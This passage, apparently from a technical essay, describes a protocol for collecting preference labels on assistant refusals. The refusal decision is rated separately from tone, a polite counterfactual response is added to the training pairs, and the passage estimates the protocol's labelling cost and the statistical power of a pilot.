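The first rater doesn't see the responses, so a rude refusal can't influence the decision about whether to refuse. An LLM judge could probably handle the second step, but using one for the first would be risky because some judges are too lenient towards refusals.

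The developer then ranks the responses by the decision and breaks ties by accuracy, openness and tone, in that order. A beats B even if the rater preferred B overall. The complaint about tone is still useful, because the developer can write a third response, C, which refuses in the same words but leaves out the remark about thieves. Adding the pair "C beats A" to the training data teaches the assistant to refuse without accusing anyone.

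The overall preference stays out of the training data but can be used to measure the attitude effect. Some raters would compare A with B, and others would compare C with B. If B wins more often against A than against C, the accusation explains the difference. Part of that difference may be a fair judgement of A's manners, and the developer would have to apply its own standard to decide whether it is.

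Using the protocol for every comparison would be expensive. If it took three times as long as an ordinary comparison and the developer used it only for the 10% of pairs that involve a refusal, total labelling time would rise by 20%. That would add roughly $100,000 to a contract of about $500,000, which Lambert gives as an example of a smaller one.

A small pilot could check whether raters judge tone and accuracy separately. Response A contains the same facts as C, so the accusation should affect answers about tone but not accuracy. If the accusation raised the share of raters who reported a factual error from 10% to 20%, a pilot with about 200 independent judgements of each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.
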